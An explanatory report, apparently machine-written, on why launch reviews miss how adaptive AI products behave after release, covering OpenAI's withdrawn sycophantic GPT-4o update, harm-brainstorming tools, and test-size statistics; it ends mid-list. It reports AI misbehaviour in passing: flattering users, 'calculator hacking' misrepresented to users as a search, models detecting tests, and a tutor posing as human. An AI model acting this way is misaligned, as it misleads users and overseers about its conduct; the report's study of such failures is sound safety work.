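# Foreseeing how adaptive AI products will behave after launch: what risk assessment can and cannot catch

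## What a launch review checks, and how products change after launch

A launch review is the set of tests and judgements a developer uses to decide whether to release an AI model, a product built on one, or an update. In April 2025 OpenAI, which makes the chatbot ChatGPT, released an update to its model GPT-4o. The update had scored well in tests and users who tried it early liked it, but OpenAI withdrew it within days because it flattered people, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive acts.

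That fault is called sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of truth or the user's interest. It belongs to the wider subject of emergent post-deployment behaviour, meaning behaviour by a product or its users that did not show in the launch review but appears in real use. The subject matters most for adaptive products, which are AI products whose behaviour changes after release through updates, memory of the user, the course of a conversation, or training on user feedback. General chatbots are adaptive products, as are many AI tutors, which use a language model to explain material to a learner, set exercises and comment on the answers.

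*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report for the US standards agency NIST, gives several reasons why testing before release is not enough. Developers mostly test in controlled settings, which leave out much of what real users do. The same input can produce different outputs, so a good answer in a test does not guarantee a good answer later. Some models also show evaluation awareness, meaning they detect that they are being tested, which may change how they behave. The report therefore recommends post-deployment monitoring, which means measuring a system and how it is used after release.

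### The stages of a launch review

On 2 May 2025, OpenAI published *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, which explains what went wrong with GPT-4o and describes the company's launch review procedure. It is one company's account of its own practice, and it lists four kinds of check.

Offline evaluations test a model on a fixed set of prompts, without real users. A grader, which is a model or program, labels each response as showing a given behaviour or not. OpenAI used these tests to assess the new model's ability in mathematics, coding and conversation, its personality, and its likely usefulness. The scores are easy to misread as prevalence, which is the share of real conversations, messages or users in which a behaviour occurs. In *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), OpenAI explains that its mental health tests deliberately use prompts likely to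 draw out bad responses, so a 10% failure rate on them does not mean that one real conversation in ten goes wrong.

The next check on the list was hands-on testing, in which experienced model designers on staff talked with each new version at length. OpenAI informally called these sessions "vibe checks". The testers judged whether the model felt helpful and respectful, and whether it followed the Model Spec, the company's public description of how its models should behave. The results were impressions, and the company acknowledged that they rested partly on taste.

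OpenAI used safety evaluations to check whether the model met the company's minimum standard on harm. Most dealt with malicious users trying to do direct damage, though the company also tested answers to questions about suicide and health. For its most advanced models, it also checked whether the release could help someone carry out a cyberattack or build a biological weapon. Those models, and products with risky new features, also went through red teaming, in which people or programs deliberately try to make a system misbehave. Routine updates to existing models did not automatically go through red teaming.

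The last stage was small A/B tests, in which a developer gives a new version to a random share of users and compares their reactions with those of the rest. OpenAI counted thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, asked users to choose between answers side by side, and looked at patterns of use. This was the only stage that involved ordinary users, and it mainly measured whether they liked what they got. Rao and colleagues count a system as deployed once it is in even partial working operation, so an A/B test is already a deployment by their definition.

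Only the safety evaluations could formally block a launch. OpenAI had begun to test for hallucinations (confident false statements) and deception, but it used those results mainly to track progress. Managers considered offline scores, staff impressions and A/B results, then made the decision by judgement. This left a gap for behaviour like sycophancy. Most of the checks that could have stopped the release concerned malicious users, so they did not cover a chatbot flattering an ordinary person into a bad decision. Flattery also tends to raise the ratings that an A/B test collects.

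### What OpenAI has changed since

The list of checks has grown. In the same account, OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy and to treat hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as possible grounds for blocking a launch, even when the evidence was qualitative and the A/B results looked good. For some releases, it also planned an "alpha" phase in which volunteers would try a model early. This is a form of staged rollout, in which a company releases a product to a small group first and widens access if nothing goes wrong. In October 2025, OpenAI added emotional reliance on the chatbot and mental health emergencies other than suicide to its standard tests for every future model.

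In June 2026, OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* introduced a different kind of test called deployment simulation, in which an unreleased model responds to real past conversations to estimate how it will behave after release. OpenAI wanted to address two weaknesses of prepared test sets. Testers write or select prompts to find particular faults, so they miss faults they have not thought of, and models can often distinguish artificial prompts from real ones.

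By September 2026 the review also covered long conversations. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report that accompanies the model, describes multi-turn tests in which a second program played a user in distress and adapted its messages to the model's replies. OpenAI measured the share of all the model's messages that complied with its policies, whereas its standard tests score only the last message. The card also includes separate tests for users under 18, covering emotional reliance, eating disorders and four other areas, and a test built from conversations in which users had reported factual errors.

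Part of the review now takes place while OpenAI's own staff use a model. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes limited internal use of a model built for long tasks. Staff saw failures that the existing tests had not captured, so OpenAI paused access, built new tests from those failures and then restored limited access. OpenAI did not let employees use GPT-6 Astra at all until the model had passed what the company calls "blocking" alignment tests, which check whether a model keeps to its instructions and limits. In November 2026 OpenAI began a first phase of embedded assessments, in which the outside organisations Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire evaluate its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring.

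Updates also get more public scrutiny. OpenAI had not announced the GPT-4o update in advance because it expected the change to be subtle. When it updated two smaller models in October 2026, it published a separate safety report on GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna (2026), with tests for under-18 use, mental health, hallucination and deception. Such reports show fairly clearly what the company tests, but less clearly how bad a score would have to be to stop a release.

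### Five ways in which behaviour changes after release

A product can pass all of these checks and still behave differently months later. The table lists the five ways this can happen. The tutor examples and the chatbot example for memory are hypothetical. The other chatbot examples are based on changes or risks that OpenAI has described.

| Route | Chatbot | Tutor | Do the model's weights change? |
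|---|---|---|---|
| The developer updates the model or its instructions | A new version answers people in distress more carefully | A new version gives full solutions where the old one gave hints | Yes if the developer retrains the model; no if it only rewrites the instructions |
| The product remembers the user | It has stored that a user is proud of a business plan, and goes on praising the plan | It has stored that a pupil is weak at fractions, and still sets easy exercises months later | No |
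| A long conversation shifts the replies | It offers a crisis line at first, and after many messages gives an unsafe answer | It refuses to reveal an answer at first, and gives in after the tenth request | No |
| The developer trains the model on user feedback | Agreeable replies earn more thumbs-up, and become more common | Pupils rate easy explanations highly, and later versions ask them fewer questions | Yes |
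| Users find new uses | People bring deeply personal decisions to a general assistant | Pupils have the tutor write their homework | No |

A model's weights are the numbers that determine how it turns one text into another. Training sets them, and in products of this kind they stay fixed until the developer trains the model again, however many people use it. The text the model receives can vary with each request. It includes the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), any stored notes about the user, the conversation so far, and the new message. A change in any of these can change the reply, even though the weights are the same as on the day of the review.

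Updates are the most visible way a product changes after launch, and they are frequent. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year, each combining many small adjustments that teams had tested separately. A single update can change behaviour substantially. OpenAI compared the August and October 2025 versions of GPT-5, then ChatGPT's default model, on sets of difficult prompts. The share of acceptable responses rose from 27% to 93% on mental health and from 51% to 98% on emotional reliance. On extremism it fell from 93.3% to 92.5%, a difference small enough to be noise. The large changes in this case were intended. A new system prompt takes effect faster than an update to the model because it needs no training. OpenAI used one to tone down the sycophantic version of GPT-4o within hours, before it had restored the previous version.

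Memory works by adding stored information to the text the model receives. OpenAI found that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that it did so broadly. The same mechanism can also protect people. ChatGPT has a safeguard that carries warning signs of self-harm or violence forward from earlier conversations. When OpenAI tested it on everyday chats, users showed no meaningful preference between replies with and without it.

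In a long conversation, most of what the model reads is the conversation so far. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) acknowledges that the company's safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges, and that parts of the model's safety training may degrade as a conversation grows. An offline evaluation of single questions cannot detect any such degradation, however many questions it has.

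Training on feedback changes the model's weights. In reinforcement learning, the model writes several responses, and the training procedure scores them with a set of reward signals and makes highly rated responses more likely. For the April 2025 update, OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, and OpenAI believes the new signal, together with other changes, weakened the main signal that had held sycophancy in check. This is a feedback loop, in which a system's outputs change its users or its data, which then change the system's later outputs.

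People can start using a product in new ways even when the product itself hasn't changed. This causes distribution shift, a difference between the inputs a system was tested on and those it receives in use. In May 2025, OpenAI wrote that people had started to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it had not seen as much even a year earlier. With an AI tutor, the most likely new use is cognitive offloading, in which learners have the system do thinking they were meant to do themselves. The tutor's answers may all be correct and polite while the pupil learns nothing, and a test that grades the answers one by one would not detect the problem.

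A product can also change through several of these routes at once. The April 2025 update included changes to feedback, memory and the freshness of the model's data, and OpenAI reported that each had looked beneficial by itself. A retrained model, including one trained on feedback, reaches users only when the developer releases it, so the developer can conduct a new launch review first. But memories build up, conversations lengthen and users discover new purposes without a new release. The developer must either simulate those changes beforehand or find them by monitoring.

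### Three meanings of "unforeseen"

When a developer calls a behaviour unforeseen, it may mean that nobody imagined it. For example, OpenAI's list of undesired behaviours for its GPT-5 models did not include "calculator hacking", in which a model used a web browser tool to do sums and presented this to the user as a search. Even then, people have often foreseen the general class of failure, though not the particular form it takes. Calculator hacking is a form of reward hacking, where a model finds a way to score well in training without doing what its trainers wanted, and researchers had known about that general problem for years.

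The word can also describe a behaviour that people had imagined but not measured. OpenAI staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time before April 2025, and the company was researching emotional reliance, but no test in the launch review tracked either. A behaviour also counts as unmeasured if the developer tested for it only under conditions where it does not arise, such as in single replies when the problem starts after a hundred messages.

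In other cases, someone measured or noticed the behaviour before launch, but the launch went ahead. Before OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, some of its expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. The company weighed this against good test scores and favourable reactions from users and released the update, a decision it later called wrong. The problem is hard to call unforeseen, because there was a warning and the company gave it too little weight in its decision.

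One episode can fall under more than one of these meanings. In the GPT-4o update, no test measured sycophancy, and the testers' unease did not stop the release. The distinction matters because the remedies have little in common. If nobody imagined the harm, the developer needs to search more widely for possible harms, with more and different people taking part. If nobody measured the behaviour, the developer needs a new test and enough data to detect a behaviour that may be rare. If people saw the warning and released the product anyway, more testing would have added little, and the developer needs to change who can halt a launch and on what evidence.

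## How developers try to imagine harms before launch

A developer can write a test for a harm only after someone has thought of it. To prepare for a launch review, developers therefore run exercises in which people, and more recently language models, list what could go wrong with a product and whom it could hurt. These exercises rely on imagination and judgement because nobody is using the product yet.

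### The failures-of-imagination argument

Boyarskaya, Olteanu and Crawford (2020), in *Overcoming Failures of Imagination in AI Infused System Development and Deployment*, argued that researchers and developers often miss harms because they picture the future too narrowly. They examined 35 papers accepted at NeurIPS, a machine learning conference that had just begun asking researchers for a statement on how their work could cause harm. Some researchers counted only war or mass disaster as harm. Others left the responsibility to the engineers and users who would later apply their work, or used the statement to advertise their method. A few did better, considering several affected groups and admitting how little they could foresee. The paper illustrates these patterns with quotations but doesn't report how common each was.

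Checklists offer limited help, in the authors' view, because a general checklist ignores differences between products and can narrow the search to the harms its writers had in mind. People also use products in ways the makers never planned. For example, developers built some sentiment classifiers (programs that judge the mood of a text) to assess product reviews, and people later used them to predict suicidal intent.

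Boyarskaya and colleagues also cite a dilemma described by David Collingridge, a writer on technology policy. While a technology is new and easy to change, nobody can foresee why it will need changing, and by the time the need is clear, changing it is slow and expensive. The problem is a little less severe for software, since OpenAI could withdraw its April 2025 update within days. But a school that has built its homework around an AI tutor would find it harder to make changes.

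The paper recommended that developers widen their search for harms by considering more of the people a product affects, including those who never use it. It also recommended asking what the product lets people do and in what circumstances that could hurt someone, and consulting affected people and subject experts throughout. The methods below try to do this systematically.

### Assessments, workshops and red teaming

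An impact assessment is a structured review of what a planned system will do, whom it may affect, what could go wrong and how to reduce the damage. Metcalf, Moss and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithmic Impact Assessments and Accountability*, describe such assessments as a way to make harms visible and settle who is accountable for them. Companies have created forms for these assessments. *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (2025), a study of responsible AI (RAI) work, cites Microsoft's template for reviewing a product before release.

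How well the forms work is less clear. For *Assessing AI Impact Assessments* (2023), researchers had teams in a classroom complete one of three prominent forms for a hypothetical video chatbot, either a general one or one that interviewed job candidates. The forms could prompt people to imagine harms, but participants doubted that teams could use them to foresee or reduce harm in practice.

Teams often start from a list of known risks. The largest is the MIT AI Risk Repository. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) reports that the repository contains 1,725 risks from 74 published frameworks. A list helps a team remember risks that others have already identified, but it can't include those that nobody has noticed yet.

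Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, propose a more systematic search for harms, using methods borrowed from nuclear power and aerospace. They object that developers usually test a selection of familiar hazards and don't write down their assumptions. Under their method, assessors go through a system's capabilities, knowledge and possible actions, and ask what harm could follow from each. They trace the steps from the system to the harm and record the evidence. They place likelihood and severity in broad bands, such as powers of ten, because the data rarely support an exact figure. Wisakanto and colleagues accept that any search will miss some risks, and advise leaving a margin for them.

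Workshops involve more people and allow freer speculation. In a Futures Wheel, participants write the product in the middle of a sheet, suppose that it has become common, and ask what happens next. They write the consequences in a ring around the product, then add the consequences of those in a second ring, and so on to a third. For an AI tutor, they might write that pupils get help at home, then that their homework has fewer mistakes, then that teachers overestimate what the class understands. In Empathy Mapping, participants choose one affected person and write down what that person sees, says, does, hears, thinks and feels.

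Red teaming differs from these exercises because it produces actual behaviour. Testers can work through a list of known harms or probe freely for problems that nobody has listed. Free probing is the closest a developer comes to searching for unknown harms before launch, but testers see only how the product responds to what they think to try in the time they have. Smaller companies may have little time for this. In *AI Failures in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer* (2025), developers of AI-based software said they were short of money, staff and specialists to deal with failures, and found it hard to anticipate them comprehensively.

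### Tools in which a language model proposes harms

Since 2023 researchers have built tools that use language models to help imagine harms. One of them, AHA! (Buçinca, Pham and colleagues, 2023), starts from a short description of a planned system and draws up a table. GPT-3 suggests the stakeholders for the rows, and the columns list ways the system could misbehave. Each cell becomes a short scene addressed to "you", such as one in which you are a job applicant whom the system has wrongly judged unqualified. Paid online workers and GPT-3 then complete the scene with a harm that might follow.

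A test of AHA! on five systems, including ones for hiring, loans and medical diagnosis, produced 4,113 possible harms. The 98 workers and GPT-3 produced similar numbers of distinct harms but different types, so combining them gave a wider range than either alone. Nine responsible AI professionals who reviewed the results found harms they thought they would have missed. They also warned that the tool could save people the work of thinking up harms but leave them with thousands to read through.

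Farsight, by Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Farsight*, puts harm-finding inside the software where people write prompts for a new AI feature. The authors had first interviewed ten Google employees who did such work. None of the six without expertise in responsible AI usually considered harms while doing it. Farsight works in three steps:

1. It compares the user's prompt with more than 3,000 news reports in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported AI failures. A symbol shows how many reports are similar, as a rough signal of risk.
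2. If the user clicks the symbol, a sidebar lists the most similar reports. It also shows possible uses of the feature that a language model has written, each with a possible harm, sorted into intended uses, high-stakes uses and misuse.
3. The user can then open a diagram that branches from the feature to its uses, from each use to the people affected, and from each person to possible harms. The model fills in the branches, and the user edits, deletes, adds and rates them.

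The Farsight paper gives the example of a teacher building a tool that comments on pupils' essays. Farsight suggests that pupils may feel they no longer get personal feedback, and the teacher adds that checking the tool's comments could take longer than marking the essays.

Wang and colleagues tested Farsight on 42 Google employees. Participants first had ten minutes to list harms from an email summariser without help. They then assessed a program for detecting toxic text. For this task, 14 people used the full Farsight, 14 used a lighter version without the diagram, and 14 used a written guide made from Microsoft's harm-modelling questions and a published list of harm types. Finally, all participants listed harms from an article summariser, again without help. On average, the final lists were 2.42 harms longer than the first in the Farsight group, 3.00 longer in the lighter version's group,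 and 0.14 shorter in the guide's group. Most participants had initially started by thinking about technical faults, but after using any of the aids, more started with who would use a feature and how.

Seven raters, four of whom co-wrote the study, scored the harms for likelihood and severity without knowing which aid had prompted them. The average scores did not change in any group. But the raters barely agreed with one another. On a scale where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement, their agreement was 0.14 for likelihood and 0.09 for severity, so the scores can't show whether the additional harms were worth worrying about.

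AHA! and Farsight used GPT-3 and PaLM 2, which are now several generations old. In *When and How AI Should Assist Brainstorming for AI Impact Assessment*, Govers, Šćepanović and Quercia (2026) tested a newer assistant, built on GPT-4.1, with teams instead of individuals. They ran ten workshops with 54 people in all, and half of the teams used the assistant. Six teams considered a chatbot companion and four considered a system for allocating donor kidneys.

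For the chatbot, the teams with the assistant produced 48% more ideas, counting benefits, risks and remedies together. Benefits rose from 29 to 68, but risks rose only from 80 to 96. Expert raters judged the assisted teams' risks more plausible, more probable and more severe. For the kidney system, risks rose from 42 to 46 with little change in quality. With so few teams, one talkative group could shift these totals.

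They also observed, more importantly for adaptive products, that the risks people thought of more often concerned society as a whole and effects over time, whereas the assistant mostly proposed faults in what the model could do. Teams with the assistant still wrote most of the ideas themselves and tended to use it when they were stuck or short of time. One participant said that the team became less critical of its suggestions under time pressure. *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Supporting Anticipatory Impact Assessment* (2024) raises the related concern that a model's suggestions may carry the biases of its training data.

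RiskLens (Tang, Zhang and Huang, 2026) searches past incidents for ones that could recur in a new product. When GPT-4o compared its recommendations with those of a simple text search, it preferred RiskLens in 86.2% of pairs. GPT-4o had also supplied the relevance scores used to train RiskLens, so this result partly measures how well the tool learned to match GPT-4o's judgments, although a human rater agreed with GPT-4o on 86% of a sample of 50 pairs. RiskLens also did better than the text search on products from the following twenty months, but that test measured whether GPT-4o found the suggested incidents relevant, not whether anything similar later happened to those products. Twenty-one participants rated their own risk plans higher after using the tool, but there was no control group, and people may rate a second attempt higher even without the tool.

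These studies offer some evidence that structure and outside suggestions help people imagine a wider range of harms. In the chatbot workshops of Govers and colleagues, both structured methods clearly did better than free discussion. But the studies measured only how long the lists of harms were or how highly someone rated them. None of the four ran the kind of trial needed to show that a tool prevents harm, in which researchers would assign the tool to some product teams at random, see which teams changed their products, and follow those products into use.

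### How Google developed LearnLM-Tutor

Google's development of LearnLM-Tutor shows how a company can imagine a harm and then test for it. *Towards Responsible Development of Generative AI for Education* (Jurenka, Kunesch and colleagues, 2024) describes how the tutor was built from Google's general model Gemini 1.0. The account is now dated, because Google announced in May 2025 that it had built LearnLM into Gemini 2.5, and LearnLM has also had a classroom trial.

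The team began with two workshops in Britain, one with 60 learners (mostly university students) and one with 34 educators (mostly secondary school teachers). Small groups imagined a learner in difficulty and discussed how AI could help or make matters worse. Teachers worried about false statements, cheating, and learners coming to depend on AI. The team also interviewed six teachers and academics, and followed three adults through a programming course while researchers posed as the AI tutor in a chat window.

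The team used this work and the research literature to write impact assessments. These covered false or biased answers, a teaching level that varied unfairly between learners, loss of autonomy, emotional dependence, intrusive data collection, cheating, and wider inequality in education. The team then wrote policies for the tutor based on these risks, such as policies on pretending to be human, medical advice, and neutrality in subjects like history.

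To test compliance, the team wrote prompts likely to provoke a violation and had another language model grade the answers. The first version of the tutor pretended to be human in 62% of these tests, the second in 2% and the final version in none. The share of tests in which it made up sensitive personal details about itself fell from 6% to zero.

The team had trained the tutor on many examples that welcomed learners' questions, to encourage learners to ask more. As a result, early versions also praised harmful questions, calling them great questions before declining to answer. The first version had a failure rate of 73% on a set of harmful questions. After the team filtered the training data and added safety examples, the rate fell to 47%, then 43%, 8% and finally 2%. The team also changed its red teaming to look for other side effects of the teaching examples.

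Human red teamers attacked the tutor through the questions and the lesson material, and Google employees tried it more freely in internal trials. The team also used an automated method that turned the tutor's replies into new learner questions, sampled several answers to each, and kept the worst policy violations. Repeating this over many exchanges exposed failures that appeared only in longer conversations.

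Real students then used the tutor in an introductory programming course at Arizona State University. Of 113 who opted in, 74 used it, and the researchers interviewed ten of the active users. Most preferred it to other help with the course. Three were not confident they could keep learning to code without it, and one described feeling deeply emotionally engaged with it. The teachers in the workshop had foreseen dependence, and the team had tested for behaviour that might encourage emotional attachment, such as pretending to be human. But those tests measured what the tutor said rather than how learners came to feel, which the interviews recorded. Ten volunteers are too few to show how common such reliance was.

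The team held launch reviews for products that used LearnLM-Tutor, widened access in stages, including a restricted beta, and kept monitoring the tutor's performance and users' comments. It advised against using the tutor in any other product without first assessing the harms specific to that product.

### How often imagined harms match those that occur

OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) is one of the few published comparisons between the misuse a developer expected and the misuse it found. It covers almost two years after the company opened GPT-3, an early language model, to outside developers in June 2020. OpenAI had prepared mainly for influence operations, in which governments or other groups spread misleading political content. It then caught hundreds of people and groups misusing the model for a much wider range of purposes, including spam for dubious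 medical products and role-play of racist fantasies. The company had not anticipated some of these uses and had underestimated how common others would be.

The wrong expectation also shaped the safeguards. People running influence operations had previously written long misleading articles by hand, so OpenAI limited the length of GPT-3's outputs. In a pilot study, the limit had little effect on policy violations, and the company came to think that short posts promoting misleading content might be the greater danger. The account gives no figures for each type of misuse, and it covers only the misuse that OpenAI detected. Skilled influence operations would try to stay hidden, so the company may have caught few of them.

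Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues (2025), in *The AI Model Risk Catalog*, collected about 461,000 model cards, the descriptions that developers publish alongside their models, from the model-sharing site Hugging Face. Only 14% had a section on risks, and 96% of those sections were exact copies of others. The team extracted 2,863 distinct risks from the rest and compared them with researchers' risks in the MIT repository and with 869 incidents in the AI Incident Database. Developers wrote mostly about technical limitations, safety and bias. Researchers gave more space to governance, effects on society and threats to human agency, which together accounted for fewer than 15% of incidents. The largest share of incidents involved malicious use and misinformation, which both groups gave too little attention.

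This comparison shows a mismatch in emphasis, but it does not show that developers failed to foresee the harms. A developer who gives fraud a single line in a list of risks has still foreseen it, even if many frauds follow. The comparison also covers whole categories across the industry, so it does not show whether the developer of a particular system had listed the harm that the system later caused.

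Allmendinger and colleagues matched AI incidents to individual companies and checked whether each company had already disclosed that type of risk. Companies listed on US stock markets must tell investors about their important risks. Across 1,901 incidents with company filings from before and after, the company had disclosed the type of risk beforehand in 44.8% of cases. In 50%, it disclosed the risk neither before the incident nor in its next filing. The filings covered 67% of system failures, such as errors and security breaches, but only 2% of harms to society, such as damage to the news media. In November 2024, when Google's Gemini chatbot told a student to die, Google's parent company Alphabet had already disclosed a risk of that type. It had not disclosed the type of risk involved when a change to its search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news sites by 60–80%.

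These figures are a poor measure of foresight because they could understate or overstate it. Companies write such filings for investors, so they may leave out a harm that they foresaw but that would cost them nothing. But the study sorted every risk into one of only 24 types, and almost half of the valid matches rested on a general sentence about the company's AI as a whole, which a company can write without having foreseen anything specific about the product that later failed.

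The incident records also have gaps. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) points out that definitions differ on whether a near miss counts, and that it is unclear whether a recurring failure is one incident or many. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (2025) warns of reporting bias, because the databases contain only what someone has reported publicly, often in the press. A chatbot telling a student to die makes headlines, but slow harms, such as a pupil learning less algebra after a year of relying on an AI tutor, do not. These comparisons therefore reveal very little about whether developers foresee slow harms.

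## What a test of limited size can reveal

Even when someone has foreseen a harm and written a test for it, the test's size limits what the result can show. A typical safety test has a few hundred or a few thousand prompts, while a popular chatbot may handle millions of conversations a day. A fault too rare to appear in a fair, correctly graded test can therefore still occur every day in use.

### What a clean result allows

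Suppose a developer tests a chatbot in n conversations and none of them goes wrong. Let p be the true failure rate, the probability that any one conversation goes wrong. If the conversations are independent, so that a failure in one makes a failure in another no more or less likely, the chance of a clean test is (1 − p)^n. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a clean test would happen only 5% of the time:

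(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n.

Statisticians call this the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons reporting series of operations with no deaths or complications. They advised using it for samples of more than 30. The rule gives only an upper limit, and the true rate could be far lower or even zero.

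If 3,000 test conversations are all clean, the failure rate could still be as high as 3/3,000, or 0.1%. At 10 million conversations a day, that would mean up to 10,000 failures a day. To lower that limit to ten a day, the developer would need 3 million clean test conversations.

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applied the same arithmetic to AI safety tests. The table shows how likely a test is to miss a fault in the model. The 520-prompt column matches the size of AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, and 2,100 prompts was the size of the largest of the eight test sets Kaur examined. The last column assumes 10 million conversations a day.

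| True failure rate | Chance that 520 prompts show nothing | Chance that 2,100 prompts show nothing | Chance that 10,000 prompts show nothing | Prompts needed to cut that chance to 5% | Failures a day in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | 299 | 100,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 59.4% | 12.2% | under 0.1% | 2,995 | 10,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 94.9% | 81.1% | 36.8% | 29,956 | 1,000 |
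| 1 in 100,000 | 99.5% | 97.9% | 90.5% | 299,572 | 100 |

Kaur argues that safety tests have some value, and the first row supports this. A few hundred prompts are enough to detect a fault that occurs once in a hundred conversations. But each tenfold drop in the failure rate requires a test ten times as large, and no practical test is large enough to detect the rarest faults.

Launch reviewers often have to determine whether an update is better than the previous version, which takes more data than estimating an upper bound on one model's failure rate. Kaur calculates that a developer needs about 3,700 prompts for each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the failure rate from 1% to 0.5%.

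If a fault occurs with probability p in each conversation, the chance of seeing it at least once in n conversations is 1 − (1 − p)^n. A test of 3,000 conversations has a 0.3% chance of revealing a fault that occurs once in a million. Ten million conversations are almost certain to include at least one case, and include ten on average. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) likewise concludes that events nobody saw during development are likely to become prominent in use.

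The formula also applies to a single user. Suppose a pupil has 1,000 exchanges with an AI tutor in a school year, and each has an independent 0.1% chance of containing a seriously wrong explanation. The pupil then has a 63% chance of receiving at least one.

### Why messages are not separate trials

Replies within a conversation are not independent, because earlier ones, such as agreement with a user's mistaken belief, become part of the text that shapes later ones. Failures therefore tend to cluster, so many conversations contain none and a few contain several. For a given average failure rate, this clustering makes a test more likely to find no failures, so finding none is weaker evidence of a low failure rate than it would be if the replies were independent.

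Survey statisticians correct for clustering with the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of messages per conversation and ρ measures how alike the results within a conversation are, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). Dividing the number of messages by the design effect gives the effective sample size, which is the number of independent messages that would provide about as much information. For example, 3,000 conversations of 20 messages each contain 60,000 messages. If ρ is 0.1, the design effect is 2.9 and the effective sample size is about 20,700. If ρ is 1, the design effect is 20 and the effective sample size is 3,000.

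This correction is approximate, and Kaur recommends modeling the clustering statistically when the clustering is strong. A simpler precaution is to count conversations instead of messages. If the product remembers its users, each person's conversations are connected too, so the developer should count users instead.

Kaur gives an example of how easily prompts and responses get mixed up as units. Anthropic tested its Claude 2 model on 328 prompts, sampling five responses to each, and reported harmful behaviour on four prompts. That gives a 95% range of 0.33% to 3.09% for the share of prompts that can cause trouble. But users receive responses, and Anthropic did not report how many of the 1,640 responses were harmful. On one of the four prompts, the model went wrong in about half of its responses.

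Red teaming has an even larger gap between the number of messages and the number of trials. An expert who sends a hundred messages, choosing each in light of the last reply, has run one trial. A second trial needs another tester to start afresh. One such trial can still provide as much evidence as thousands of fixed prompts if the tester is good at telling safe models from unsafe ones. In Kaur's hypothetical example, a red-teaming campaign finds a fault in 90% of unsafe models and raises an alarm over 10% of acceptable ones. If the question is whether the failure rate is one in 1,000 or one in 2,000, a campaign that finds nothing is as much evidence of safety as about 4,400 clean prompts. Developers rarely know these two percentages for their own red teams, so they can't tell how strongly a clean result suggests that a model is safe.

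### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

Testing a prompt only once can mislead, because a language model usually chooses its words partly at random. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) compared the verdict on a single response from a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, with the majority verdict over 20 responses to the same prompt. The two differed for about 7.5% of prompts.

Stronger models have the same problem. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 simple tasks, such as counting mugs in a picture or following a formatting rule. The tasks form 136 families, each with four versions of the same task that differ in details such as names or layout. Every model answered every prompt six times.

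Besides ordinary accuracy, Kelly and colleagues report pass@4, the probability that at least one of four attempts is right, and pass^4, the probability that all four are right. If a model gets a prompt right in five of six attempts, its ordinary accuracy on that prompt is 83%. Its pass@4 is 100%, because any four attempts include a correct one. Its pass^4 is 33%, because only 5 of the 15 possible sets of four attempts leave out the wrong answer. The strictest score requires four correct answers on each of the four versions in a family, or 16 in total.

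The five best models answered 96% to 98% of prompts correctly on a single attempt. All five could solve at least one version of every family, but on average they had only an 85.8% chance of getting all 16 answers right. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 percentage points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on single attempts and 29.4 points behind on the strictest score, though a small part of the gap came from refusals. An average accuracy score can therefore make two products look similar when one fails its users much more often.

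For the twelve best models, failures were only weakly correlated within a family of similar prompts (0.09 to 0.20). In most families with a failure, the model had failures on just one version and answered the other three correctly every time. A tutor that handles one fractions problem well may therefore fail on a reworded one, and launch reviewers learn more from testing several versions than the small differences between them might suggest.

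The team kept only prompts that had made at least one model fail, so these scores don't measure how often models fail on everyday requests, which are easier for them. Individual human testers got 90.8% of the original versions right on a single attempt, without tools. About three-quarters of the models' wrong answers came from misreading images, which matters more for an AI tutor that marks photographed worksheets than for one that only reads text.

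The amount of reasoning a model does before answering also affected its consistency. Switching GPT-6.2 Astra from its highest reasoning setting to a low one reduced ordinary accuracy from 97.8% to 94.9%, but it reduced the chance of 16 correct answers from 92.4% to 74.3%. A developer who lowers this setting after launch to save money could make a product noticeably less reliable without changing the model's weights, and a test with one attempt per prompt might barely show the decline.

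### Forecasting rare failures from small tests

Repeated attempts can also show that a prompt is risky before it has caused a failure in an ordinary test. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), most of whom worked at Anthropic, used this idea in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* to predict failures in large deployments from small tests.

Their method starts from a query's elicitation probability, the probability that a response to that query shows the unwanted behaviour. A query with an elicitation probability of 1% will usually pass a test that samples one response, but it is still much more dangerous than a query with a probability of one in a billion. In a large deployment, much of the risk comes from the few queries with the highest probabilities. The aim is to estimate how high those will be among, say, 100,000 queries after testing only 1,000. The method has four steps:

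1. The developer estimates the elicitation probability p of each test query, either by sampling many responses or by reading the probability of a particular response directly from the model.
2. The developer converts each probability into a score, −log(−log p). Higher probabilities get higher scores, and the conversion spreads out very small probabilities so that they can fit on a straight line.
3. The developer takes the ten highest scores and plots each against the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high. The developer then fits a straight line to the ten points.
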